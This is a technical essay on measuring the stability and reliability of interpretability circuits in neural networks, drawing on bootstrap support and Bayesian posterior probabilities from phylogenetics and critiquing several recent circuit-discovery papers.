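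Méloux and colleagues list several limits to their study. They tested only the EAP family of methods on whole circuits, and measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, on two tasks. All three tasks in the study follow fairly clear rules. Their index also counts every edge equally, so changes among minor edges could hide a stable core of important ones.

### Reading a Jaccard index

A Jaccard index is lower than most people's idea of overlap. If two circuits each have 100 edges and share 72, the index is 72 divided by the 128 edges in either, or 0.56. For circuits of equal size, the shared fraction is

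$$f=\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean index over at least 100 bootstrap data sets is above 0.8, which means sharing about 89% of edges. Of their eight pairings of model and task, only GPT-2 small on agreement meets this threshold, and its circuit has one edge.

The 0.8 threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two seven-edge circuits that differ by one edge have an index of 6/8, or 0.75, so a collection of seven-edge circuits averages above 0.8 only if more than a fifth of the pairs are identical.

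Large circuits, by contrast, can overlap a lot by chance. If each circuit contains a random fraction *q* of all edges, the expected index is about *q*/(2 − *q*).

| Share of all edges in each circuit | Edges, in GPT-2 small | Index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 |
| 3% | 975 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 9,747 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 22,744 | 0.54 |

An index of 0.56 is therefore about a thousand times the value expected by chance for a circuit of 32 edges, but barely above the chance value for a circuit containing 70% of the network.

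*Circuit Condensation* (2026) is unusual in reporting this comparison. Its method trains a model further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and the paper compares the circuits from three random seeds. For indirect object identification, the index was 0.53, or 205 times its chance value. For completing Python documentation, it was 0.76 but only 45 times its chance value. In indirect object identification, 93% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one, so the circuits differed mostly in how many edges they included. The overlap between random sets of edges is an easy standard to beat, however, because some edges, such as those between neighbouring MLP blocks, may appear in circuits for almost any task. A stricter test would compare the index with the overlap between circuits for two unrelated tasks.

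The 0.8 bar can be compared with the biologists' rule that 70% bootstrap support is strong if we assume that every edge that ever appeared had the same inclusion frequency. A frequency of 70% would then give an index of about 0.54, and an index of 0.8 would need a frequency of 89%. Under this assumption, the circuit bar is stricter, and the average circuit in Méloux and colleagues' study would just pass the biologists' rule.

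However, the 70% rule applies to one clade at a time, while the 0.8 threshold applies to a whole circuit. Hillis and Bull checked the 70% rule against known trees, but nobody has checked how often the edges of circuits that pass the 0.8 threshold belong to the true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a principled threshold needs wider discussion.

### One average, two very different circuits

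We can't tell from an average index which edges to trust. The average number of edges that two replicates share is roughly the sum of the squared inclusion frequencies, and very different frequencies can give the same sum. Here are two invented cases in which every replicate has about 100 edges.

| | Edges and their inclusion frequencies | Average shared | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 139 edges at 72% | 72 | 0.56 |
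| Case 2 | 70 edges at 100%, 450 edges at about 7% | 72 | 0.56 |

In the first case, no edge appears every time. In the second, 70 edges do, and the remaining places go to edges that rarely reappear. A researcher could publish those 70 edges with some confidence after testing that they work as a circuit.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) does report frequencies for individual edges, in two vision networks. It calls edges stable if they appear in more than 90% of repeated runs, borderline from 50% to 90%, and unstable below that. Edges that start from attention heads were disproportionately likely to be unstable, which an average index could not have revealed. Stability rose steadily with the number of images.

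Unstable edges may also matter less for some purposes than others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Across two samples of sycophancy examples, the circuits had an index of only 0.58, but the steering vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The method averages over the features in the circuit, so swapping a few edges makes little difference. This instability is acceptable if the goal is only to reduce sycophancy, but not if it is to identify which connections produce it.

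### What to resample

The bootstrap treats prompts as independent draws from a large pool, but most circuit studies use prompts generated from templates. Wu and colleagues found that the template often determines which edges matter. When it does, a thousand sentences made by putting different nouns into ten templates are closer to ten pieces of evidence than to a thousand.

Suppose, for example, that there are 10 templates with 100 prompts each. An edge's average effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 between templates, and its effect on individual prompts has a standard deviation of 0.2 within a template. Its overall average effect is 0.05, and the cutoff for inclusion is 0.03.

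| What the analyst resamples | Standard error of the average | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts | 0.007 | 99.8% |
| Whole templates | about 0.032 | about 73% |

Both figures are correct. The first estimates what would happen with new nouns in the same ten templates, and the second estimates what would happen with ten new templates. Claims about "subject–verb agreement" in general require the second. Biologists resample blocks of sites for the same reason.

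A smaller complication is that, as with sites, a replicate contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. This does little harm when the score is a plain average, but an edge that is included only because of one unusual prompt drops out of every replicate that lacks that prompt. Methods that search for a circuit using all the prompts at once may also find worse circuits when they have fewer distinct prompts.

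The other complication is what to compare each replicate with. Méloux and colleagues compare replicates with one another, which imitates two research teams each collecting their own prompts. Readers of a published circuit more often want to know how much that particular circuit would change with different prompts, which requires comparing each replicate with the original. The two comparisons give different results. If an edge of the original circuit appears in 80% of replicates, a replicate agrees with the original about that edge 80% of the time, but two replicates agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

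The problems above suggest a procedure, though these studies have not tested it. The analyst scores every edge on every prompt once and stores the results, which come to about 32 million numbers for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. Each replicate then draws whole templates with replacement, averages the stored scores and applies the original selection rule. The analyst marks each edge of the original circuit with the share of replicates that include it, and lists any edges that appear often in the replicates but not in the original circuit. A thousand replicates would take little computation because none needs another run of the network. This shortcut works for methods such as EAP that average scores over prompts, but ACDC would need a full new search for each replicate.

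Resampling requires a fair number of templates. With three templates, one replicate in nine contains the same template three times, and with one template the replicates don't vary. An analyst with so few templates should report each template's circuit separately, which may be better even with more templates if they use different circuits.

Inclusion frequencies also don't show how large an edge's effect is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for the average effect of patching over a stated distribution of inputs. The intervals stay valid even if the researcher watches the results come in and decides when to stop. Edges with effects of 0.40 ± 0.05 and 0.06 ± 0.01 might both be in every replicate, but their intervals would show the difference in size. For the intervals to hold for all 32,491 edges at once, each would have to be wider.

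### Using the bootstrap to choose edges

Researchers have also used resampling to build circuits, as well as to judge finished ones. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered a competition for circuit-finding methods. They noticed that some edges seemed to help the network on one sample of prompts and hurt it on another. In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, 9.1% of edges changed sign across 10 samples. They therefore bootstrapped the prompts 10 times and kept an edge only if the interval

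$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's 10 bootstrap scores.

This interval is too narrow. The standard deviation of bootstrap scores is already an estimate of the standard error, so dividing it by √10 leaves only the error from running just 10 replicates. Suppose an edge has an average score of 0.015 with a standard error of 0.02, and the threshold is zero. A conventional 95% interval runs from −0.024 to 0.054, so the sign is uncertain. The formula gives 0.003 to 0.027, and the edge passes. With 1,000 replicates and a divisor of √1,000, almost any edge would pass, however few prompts there were. The filter removes some noisy edges, but it doesn't provide 95% confidence in the sign of those it keeps.

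The filter's effect on the circuits depended on the goal. The competition had two scores, both calculated from faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. The first measures how strongly circuits perform the task, and keeps rising if they outperform the full network. The second measures how far their behaviour is from the network's, so lower is better. On the validation data, adding the filter to the standard method improved the first score in all six pairings of model and task, but worsened the second in four of them. The worst case was indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, where the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

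Nikankin and colleagues therefore left the filter out of the method they chose for matching the network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's entry did especially well at matching the network, and suggests that removing inconsistent edges may have helped. The validation results make this doubtful. The entry more likely did well because of the team's other changes, which were to guarantee a minimum share of helpful edges and to choose the whole set of edges jointly.

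### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) go further in *Certified Circuits* and offer a proof of stability. They delete each example in the data set with a fixed probability *p*, search for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge or neuron enters the final circuit if its inclusion frequency is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%. If it is neither reliably included nor reliably excluded, the method abstains and omits it.

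The guarantee concerns edits to the data set, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing one example. An edit can affect a run only if the run keeps the edited example. The chance that a run deletes all *r* edited examples is $p^r$, so *r* edits can change an inclusion frequency by at most $1-p^r$. A frequency above τ therefore stays above one half as long as

$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}$$

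For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used a deletion rate of 60% and a threshold of 95%, which covers a single edit. For GPT-2 small, they deleted up to 99% of the prompts, which covers up to 59 edits.

They state that the certified circuit does not change under these edits, but they prove only that each certified component would still win a majority vote. With a deletion rate of 99%, 59 edits could lower a component's frequency from 95% to just over 50%. The component would keep its majority but fall below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain and drop it from the circuit.

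The largest guarantees also depend on how the software handles runs with no prompts. The language data sets had 100 prompts, so deleting 99% would leave one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. An edge could then reach a frequency of 95% only if the search included it even in runs without data. If the software instead ensures that each run has at least one prompt, the proof no longer covers 59 edits, because replacing 59 of the 100 prompts would affect about 70% of runs. The image experiments don't have this problem because they kept about 20 of 50 images per run.

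Even where the guarantee holds, it establishes only that a result is stable, not that it is true. If every prompt shares a misleading feature, edges that respond to that feature can be certified as easily as any others. Unlike the bound in stability selection, the guarantee does not limit the expected number of false selections.

Anani and colleagues also tested the method in experiments. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits for single classes reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the neurons, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% and ordinary ones 60%. However, the full network reached only 7% on those photographs, so a circuit with 94% accuracy is not reproducing what the network does. The test gives a crocodile circuit only pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that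 always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. The results for GPT-2 small are easier to interpret. Both kinds of circuit got every familiar prompt right, and the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer edges.

They also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.97 between the resulting circuits. But only the random deletions changed between seeds, while the images stayed the same. This is like running the bootstrap twice on one alignment. The high overlap shows that 1,000 runs are enough, but it doesn't show that new images would give the same circuit.

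### Labels for neurons

Interpretability researchers also label single neurons with concepts such as "dog" or "signage", choosing the concept that best matches the neuron's activity across a collection of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, bootstrapped the images 100 times and recorded how often each label was the best match. These frequencies resemble clade support more closely than support for circuit edges does, because each run gives a neuron exactly one label. Two labels therefore can't both be chosen in the same run, just as two conflicting clades can't both appear in the same tree.

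They tested two labelling methods on three image networks. NetDissect compares a neuron's activity with image regions where people have marked a concept, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text. The table shows how often a neuron received its most frequent label and how many labels were needed to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% | NetDissect: top label | NetDissect: labels for 90% |
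|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

Neither method was consistently more stable, and a single published label would often have been different with a slightly different set of images. Low percentages may overstate the disagreement because near-synonyms are counted as different labels. Most of the computing goes into running the networks on the images, and the replicates can share that step, so in one test 100 replicates took only about 30% longer than a single analysis.

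Yan and colleagues recommend reporting a set of labels for each neuron, adding the most frequent labels until the set covers, for example, 95 of the 100 runs. They also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound assumes that the right label is among the candidates and matches the neuron better than any other by some fixed margin. If the right label is missing from the set, it was chosen in at most five runs, which would be extremely unlikely if each run had a good, independent chance of choosing it.

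The proof assumes that the runs are independent, as if each used newly collected images, but all 100 resample the same collection. If that collection favours the wrong label, most of the runs will too. As an example of a bad explanation, Yan and colleagues describe a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but actually responds to a hospital's markings on the film. If nearly every cloudy lung in the collection came from that hospital, "cloudy lungs" could win all 100 runs, and doing 10,000 runs would not help.

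## Bayesian probabilities for clades and for circuits

Most readers of a tree want to know the probability that a clade is real. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, which a bootstrap percentage does not, provided that the biologist assumes a model of how sequences change and assigns every tree a probability before looking at the data (the prior). Biologists adopted the method in the 1990s. Yang and Zhu (2018) note in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that so many of the resulting probabilities are 100% that it has become common to print only the lower ones.

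### From tree probabilities to clade probabilities

Bayes' rule gives tree *T* a posterior probability, its probability after seeing the alignment *D*:

$$P(T\mid D)=\frac{P(T)\,P(D\mid T)}{\sum_{T'}P(T')\,P(D\mid T')}$$

Here *P*(*D* | *T*) is an average of the likelihood over all possible branch lengths, weighted by a prior on those lengths. Maximum likelihood would use only the best-fitting lengths. The clade posterior is the summed probability of all the trees that contain the clade *c*:

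$$P(c\mid D)=\sum_{T\ni c}P(T\mid D)$$

In Holder and colleagues' five-taxon example, A and E form a pair in two trees, which have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.24, so the pair has a posterior probability of 0.49.

With equal priors and the same fixed branch lengths as before, each informative site in the six-site ape alignment multiplies the weight of the tree it supports by 15, so the three trees have relative weights of 15³, 15 and 1. The human–chimpanzee split then has a posterior probability of 3,375/3,391, or 99.5%, whereas its bootstrap support was about 85%.

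With more taxa, the sum in the denominator has too many terms to calculate. Programs avoid calculating it by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible trees. At each step, the program proposes a small change to the current tree or its branch lengths. If the new tree is more probable, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves there with a chance equal to the new tree's probability divided by the current tree's, and the denominator cancels out of that ratio. In the ape example, a proposed move from human–chimpanzee to human–gorilla succeeds once in 225 tries and the reverse move always succeeds, so the walk spends 225 times as long on the first tree. The share of sampled trees that contain a clade estimates the clade's posterior probability.

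A walk can get stuck among similar trees for a long time, and a single stuck run looks much like a finished one. Biologists therefore start at least two independent runs and compare the clade frequencies. If a clade has a frequency of 90% in one run and 40% in the other, neither number is usable. Agreement is good evidence that the program has calculated the posterior correctly, unless both runs are stuck in the same place, but it is not evidence that the model is right.

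### When a posterior of 90% means 90%

Clade posteriors are calibrated if the true trees and branch lengths are random draws from the analyst's prior and the sequences are random draws from the analyst's model. Of the cases that produce this alignment, the posterior is then the share in which the clade is real. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* cites simulations set up this way, in which the average posterior of a group of inferences accurately predicted the proportion that were correct.

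This is an average over everything the prior allows, so it doesn't guarantee the right error rate for a particular tree, such as one with an unusually short internal branch.

It also fails if the model is wrong. In the toy example from the bootstrap section, a clade with a score of 0.52 has a 96% chance of being real when the signal strength μ is 3, and a 74% chance when μ is 1. An analyst who assumes μ is 3 when it is actually 1 will report a 96% probability for clades with this score, though only 74% of them are real.

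Huelsenbeck and Rannala tested this with simulated sequences in 2004 and concluded that posteriors were correct when the analysis used the model that had generated the data, much too high when it used a simpler model, and slightly too low when it used a more complex one. Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, argues that the posteriors in their data were slightly too high even with the right model, and increasingly so for longer sequences. But posteriors are calibrated by definition when the simulation draws from the prior, so any excess would have to come from the computation, chance, or a mismatch between the simulation and the prior. The much larger error with oversimplified models matters more, because real evolution is more complex than any model of it.

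### Why posteriors are higher than bootstrap percentages

Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, compared posterior probabilities with bootstrap support on 21 sets of real protein sequences. When both methods found the same clade, its posterior was nearly always higher than its bootstrap support, and almost every clade with bootstrap support above 80% had a posterior of 100%. A straight line fitted to the clades with bootstrap support below 85% gives a posterior of about 75% at 50% support and about 90% at 70% support.

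Some of this gap is legitimate. The table extends the earlier calculation for sites that support a split when no other sites conflict with them. It again assumes four taxa, equal priors and fixed branch lengths, here measured in expected changes per site.

| Uncontradicted sites | Bootstrap support | Posterior, branches of 0.1 | Posterior, branches of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 88% | 99.9% |
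| 2 | 86% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The bootstrap percentage depends only on how often the sites supporting a split would appear in a resampled alignment, while the posterior also depends on how improbable those sites would be on the rival trees. When branches are very short, the same change hardly ever happens twice, so a single site favours the split by a factor of about 1,500. This is why De Maio and colleagues consider the bootstrap too conservative for outbreak genomes. Mar and colleagues point out that a measure can give higher values than a conservative one without overstating the support.

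Their simulations suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. With seven-taxon data simulated and analysed under the same model, posteriors were again higher than bootstrap percentages, but reached 100% only when the bootstrap percentage was at or very near 100%. The jump to 100% at 80% bootstrap support appeared only in real data, where the model is certainly wrong in some respects. This contrast is only suggestive, though. Mar and colleagues list other possible reasons for it, including the shape of the simulated trees. They also summed support over all the branches of correctly inferred trees, which could hide a jump that affected only some branches.

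Posteriors can also contradict one another, which is a stronger reason for suspicion. *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference* (Yang, 2008) analysed 12 mitochondrial genes from five baleen whales under several models. The most probable tree always paired the fin whale with the blue whale, but the species closest to that pair differed between models.

| Model | Closest to fin and blue whale | Posterior of tree | Bootstrap support |
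|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, all changes equally likely | Grey whale | 93% | 40% |
| DNA, unequal changes and varying rates | Grey whale | 98% | 78% |
| DNA, separate settings for each codon position | Grey whale | 100% | 34% |
| Protein sequence | Antarctic minke whale | 100% | 56% |

The last two rows use the same genes from the same animals, so the trees cannot both be right. Under the third model, maximum likelihood even slightly preferred the minke tree. A reader of the bootstrap percentages would have concluded, seemingly correctly, that the data do not resolve the question.

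### A fair coin and the star tree

Two coin problems explain much of this overconfidence. In the first, a coin is exactly fair, but an analyst who doesn't know this asks whether it favours heads or tails, and considers every probability of heads equally plausible beforehand. If 10,000 tosses give 5,082 heads, the posterior probability that the coin favours heads is about 95%.

That result isn't unusual. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so one experiment in ten ends at least 82 heads away from 5,000 and gives a posterior of 95% or more for one bias or the other. More tosses don't make it rarer. With a million tosses, the standard deviation of the share of heads is ten times smaller, but a deviation ten times smaller also counts as equally strong evidence. However many tosses there are, the posterior is equally likely to land anywhere between 0% and 100%. Yang and Zhu describe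 the same behaviour for a perfectly accurate balance when the analyst asks whether it reads too high or too low.

The equivalent in phylogenetics is the star-tree paradox. In a star tree, all the lineages split at a single point, so there is no internal branch. Biologists simulated sequences on a star tree of three species and calculated the posterior probabilities of the three fully resolved trees. The probabilities varied from one simulated data set to the next, and one tree sometimes got strong support, even though the biologists had expected each probability to approach one third as the sequences got longer.

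In *The Bayesian "Star Paradox" Persists for Long Finite Sequences*, Steel and Matsen proved in 2007 that for any level of support below 100%, the chance that a given resolved tree exceeds it does not fall to zero as sequences get longer. Sites favouring one tree outnumber those favouring the others by chance, typically by an amount proportional to √*n* for *n* sites, and an excess of that size is enough to give the tree high support. The proof covers any smooth prior on branch lengths that rules out no length, provided that the three trees have equal priors. Kolaczkowski and Thornton had argued in 2006 that the paradox would disappear for very long sequences, because the posteriors were equal when they imitated infinite data by giving each pattern of letters exactly its expected frequency. Real sequences deviate from those frequencies by chance, just as 10,000 tosses of a fair coin rarely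 give exactly 5,000 heads.

This result arises because the analyst's prior gives an exactly fair coin zero probability. If coins were really drawn from that prior, the posteriors would be calibrated. One remedy is therefore to give the star tree some prior probability. If the analyst gives exact fairness a 50% prior probability, 5,082 heads yields a 95% posterior probability that the coin is fair, and the probability that it favours heads falls from 95% to about 4%. Yang and Zhu object that real lineages may never split three ways at once, and that the answer now depends heavily on the prior.

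They also consider the paradox less harmful than it looks. The estimated length of the internal branch would be close to zero on all three trees, so a biologist who looked at it would see that the trees are practically the same.

### Two wrong models and a confident answer

In the second problem, the coin is again fair, but the analyst considers only two possibilities, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. These models are equally wrong. With *x* heads in *n* tosses and equal priors, the odds for 0.6 over 0.4 are

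$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{2x-n}$$

Suppose there are 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin. The exponent is 100, and the odds for the 0.6 model are about 400 quadrillion to one. With 4,950 heads, the odds would favor the other model just as strongly. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior is between 1% and 99% for only 11 possible numbers of heads. The chance of getting one of those numbers is 27% with 1,000 tosses, 9% with 10,000 and under 1% with a million. As the data accumulate, the analyst becomes almost certain of one of the two models, and each is favored half the time.

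This is worse than the first problem because the two models make very different predictions, so their estimates wouldn't reveal that neither is better. An absolute test would reveal the problem. The winning model, in which the probability of heads is 0.6, predicts 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of 49, and the observed count is 19 standard deviations away. Bayes' rule misses this because it compares the models only with each other, and the losing model is off by even more.

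The bootstrap gives less extreme results here. If we resample the 10,000 tosses many times, about 84% of the replicates have more heads than tails, so the 0.6 model gets 84% support. Over many experiments, this support is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Support of 84% is still misleading, but nobody would take it as proof.

Models are rarely wrong to exactly the same degree. If the choice is between 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and the method favors it given enough tosses. But with 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model gets a posterior above 99% in about 15% of experiments. Such errors occur more than 1% of the time from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

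They found the same pattern in trees. In one set of simulations, they generated sequences on a star tree of four species, with some sites evolving faster than others, and analysed them with the Jukes–Cantor model, which assumes a single rate. Because the model ignores the variation in rates, all three resolved trees fit best with an internal branch of 0.01, although the true length is zero. The trees are therefore equally wrong but distinct from one another, like the 0.4 and 0.6 models, and with long sequences one of them usually gets a posterior close to 100%.

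In another set, the true tree had a very short internal branch, and the analysis made the same mistake. A wrong tree got a posterior above 99% in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of those with 10,000 sites. Over this range, more data made confident errors more common, although the true tree would eventually get the highest posterior with enough data.

Yang and Zhu think that most real analyses are of this kind, since every model of evolution is wrong and the candidate trees are often nearly equally wrong. They consider a rival explanation, that sites are not independent and programs therefore count the same evidence several times. This should affect protein-coding genes more than the DNA between them, but the posteriors are more extreme for noncoding DNA. This argument against the rival explanation isn't conclusive, because noncoding DNA also contains more information per site.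 Both effects could contribute.

### A flat prior on trees is not flat on clades

Biologists who want to avoid favouring any tree usually give every topology the same prior probability. In 2005, Pickett and Randle pointed out that this favours some clades over others. With five taxa there are 105 rooted trees. A given pair forms a clade in 15 of them, because treating the pair as a single taxon leaves four taxa, which can form 15 trees. The pair's prior is therefore 15/105, or 1/7. A given group of three forms a clade in 9 trees, because there are 3 ways to arrange the taxa within the group and 3 ways to join the group to the other two taxa. Its prior is therefore 9/105, or 3/35.

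The gap widens quickly as taxa are added. With 20 taxa, the prior probability is 1 in 37 for a given pair and about 1 in 360,000 for a given group of ten.

No other prior on fully resolved trees would fix this. A tree of five taxa has three clades out of 25 possible ones, so equal priors would have to be 3/25 each. The ten possible groups of three would then have a total probability of 1.2. But any two groups of three among five taxa conflict, so a tree can contain at most one of the ten, and their total probability cannot exceed 1.

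Wheeler and Pickett preferred the single most probable tree to a summary of clades, citing uneven clade priors as one reason. *Choice of topology estimators in Bayesian phylogenetic analysis* (2009) replied that their case rested on misinterpreting the summary statistics, and that both summaries have their uses. In *Are Unequal Clade Priors Problematic for Bayesian Phylogenetics?*, Brandley, Leaché and colleagues (2006) expected Bayesian methods to remain controversial until biologists were convinced that supposedly uninformative priors did not affect the posteriors in unexpected ways.

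The unevenness follows from assuming that all trees are equally plausible, so it is not a mistake in itself. With 20 taxa, a group of ten needs about 10,000 times as much evidence as a pair to reach the same posterior, but three or four sites that each favour the group by a factor of 15 would supply that. The prior therefore matters for short alignments and very short branches, but rarely in an analysis of thousands of informative sites.

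For circuits, a flat prior would be much worse. Giving every subset of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges the same probability is equivalent to including each edge on the toss of a fair coin. Almost all of the prior probability would then fall on circuits with between 15,900 and 16,600 edges, whereas the published circuits mentioned earlier have between 24 and 963.

### Posteriors for networks of variables

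Statisticians have already used the bootstrap and posterior probabilities on graphs more general than trees. A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between variables, such as the activity levels of genes, in which each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner applied the bootstrap to learning such networks in 1999, and Friedman and Koller computed posterior probabilities for individual edges in 2003. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) lists both approaches among current ways to quantify uncertainty about a causal graph. It also proves that, in a standard linear model, Bayesian methods are the best at detecting edges by a criterion that limits one kind of error while minimising the other.

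Posterior probabilities for edges in a Bayesian network are calculated much like those for clades in a tree. *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025) estimates an edge's posterior by the share of MCMC samples that contain it. To choose a single set of parents for a variable, the analyst can take the most probable set or every parent with a posterior above one half. The second option, called the median probability model, corresponds to the majority-rule tree, which Holder and colleagues justified using a loss function that penalizes errors.

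This precedent shows that posteriors can make sense for edges even if they don't exclude one another as clades do. But two conditions that hold for Bayesian networks do not hold for circuits. First, the variables in a Bayesian network are random even when their parents' values are known, and this randomness gives every candidate graph a likelihood. Second, each arrow in a Bayesian network is assumed to be either present or absent. A transformer's architecture already specifies which components read from which. All 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small exist, and the researcher wants to know how much each one matters for a behaviour.

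### A likelihood for a deterministic network

The likelihood *P*(*D* | *T*) makes sense for trees because evolution is a random process. A trained network, however, always computes the same output probabilities from the same prompt. Practically no circuit reproduces those probabilities exactly, so the likelihood, taken literally, would be zero for almost every circuit except the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues find randomness elsewhere, in how an edge's effect varies with the choice of prompts. This justifies a standard error for an edge's average effect, but doesn't provide a likelihood for a whole circuit. For that, the analyst has to invent an error model. The obvious one assumes that the network's measured quantity *Y* on each prompt equals the circuit's value plus random noise with standard deviation σ:

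$$\log L(C)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\left(Y_i-Y_i^{C}\right)^2+\text{constant}$$

The second coin problem returns with this formula. Suppose two different circuits are equally good, with an average squared error of 0.01 over all possible prompts, and σ is set to 0.1 to match. Suppose also that the difference between their squared errors on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 1,000 prompts, the difference in log-likelihood then has a standard deviation of about 32. The odds for one circuit over the other would typically be trillions to one, and a new set of prompts could reverse them. With σ at 1, the typical odds would be about 1.4 to one. An analyst could therefore get near-certainty or near-indifference from the same runs, depending on the choice of σ, which doesn't describe any real noise.

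Researchers also find errors that vary from prompt to prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes circuit faithfulness as low, and says that a circuit may approximate the network well on average but poorly on any individual input. Every pruned circuit is somewhat wrong, so comparing circuits always means comparing wrong models. This is probably the most important lesson from Bayesian phylogenetics for interpretability.

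Adding the true model to the comparison would solve the problem for the coin, but it creates a new one for circuits. The true model of a circuit is the whole network, which has no error, so only a prior that favours small circuits keeps it from getting the highest posterior. Suppose each edge has a 1% prior probability of being in the circuit, and including one minor edge reduces the average squared error by 0.0001. With σ at 0.1, the posterior probability that this edge belongs in the circuit passes 50% at about 920 prompts. With enough prompts, every edge with any effect would get a posterior close to 100%, so the posterior would depend as much on how many prompts the researcher wrote as on how the network works.

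### The prior and the sampler

Some existing methods already contain something like a prior. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes methods that learn a mask over the network's nodes and edges, training it for both sparsity and performance when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. If the training minimises a loss plus a penalty λ for each edge, it maximises

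$$e^{-\text{loss}}\times e^{-\lambda|C|}$$

where |*C*| is the number of edges. By analogy, the first factor acts as a likelihood and the second as a prior that includes each edge with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 1% when λ is 4.6. The result corresponds to the single most probable circuit, without any indication of how probable it is. And since researchers generally choose λ to get a convenient size of circuit, few would defend it as a statement of belief.

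A sampler for circuits would be easy to write but slow to run. It could add or remove one edge at a time, run the altered circuit, and accept or reject the change the way tree samplers do. Trying every edge of GPT-2 small once with 1,000 prompts takes about 32 million runs, and a usable sample needs many times that number.

The sampler could also get stuck. It would practically never move from one of Chen and colleagues' nearly disjoint circuits for indirect object identification to the other, because single steps would take it through circuits that fail at the task or carry hundreds of surplus edges, and each surplus edge makes a circuit 99 times less probable under a 1% prior. Comparing independent runs would reveal this if the runs started from very different circuits, but runs that all started from the circuit that EAP finds could agree perfectly and miss the other one.

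### Proposals so far

Researchers have proposed Bayesian methods for circuits more often than they have applied them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) proposes adapting Bayesian structure learning to infer the graph of interactions between components from their activity and ablations, but does not specify the likelihood. *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) derives an uncertainty score from a circuit's internal signals and presents it as a complement to Bayesian methods.

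Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. They define a probability distribution over a network's units, not the connections between them, and use it to infer each unit's causal contribution to a task. They describe the approach as inspired by Bayesian inference. To interpret such a probability as the chance that a unit belongs to the mechanism, we would need a reason to accept their way of converting task performance into probability, just as with σ.

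Parekh compares the inclusion frequency in *CIRCUS* to a posterior inclusion probability, though he acknowledges that the frequency lacks the formal guarantees. A posterior would weight each setting by how well it explains some data, whereas *CIRCUS* counts every setting on the analyst's list equally. Parekh considers a full Bayesian treatment unnecessary because there are only a few thresholds to vary, but this difference remains however few there are. His larger tests avoid the nesting problem described earlier by combining loose node thresholds with tight edge thresholds and the reverse. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma and on none of 20 in Llama. The resulting frequency measures robustness better, but it is no closer to the probability that an edge is real.

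All these approaches also require deciding whether there is one circuit to find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without testing whether the network processes the examples in the same way. A posterior over single circuits would also assume that it does.

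Two narrower uses of Bayesian ideas look more promising. One is to bootstrap the posterior, and Mar and colleagues note that biologists have used the bootstrap to assess support in Bayesian trees. In the second coin problem, recalculating the posterior for each resampled set of tosses gives almost 0% or almost 100% each time, and the average is about 84%, the same as the bootstrap support. Resampling whole templates would similarly show whether a circuit posterior depends on which prompts the researcher happened to write. The average would still not be calibrated, but it would no longer suggest false certainty.

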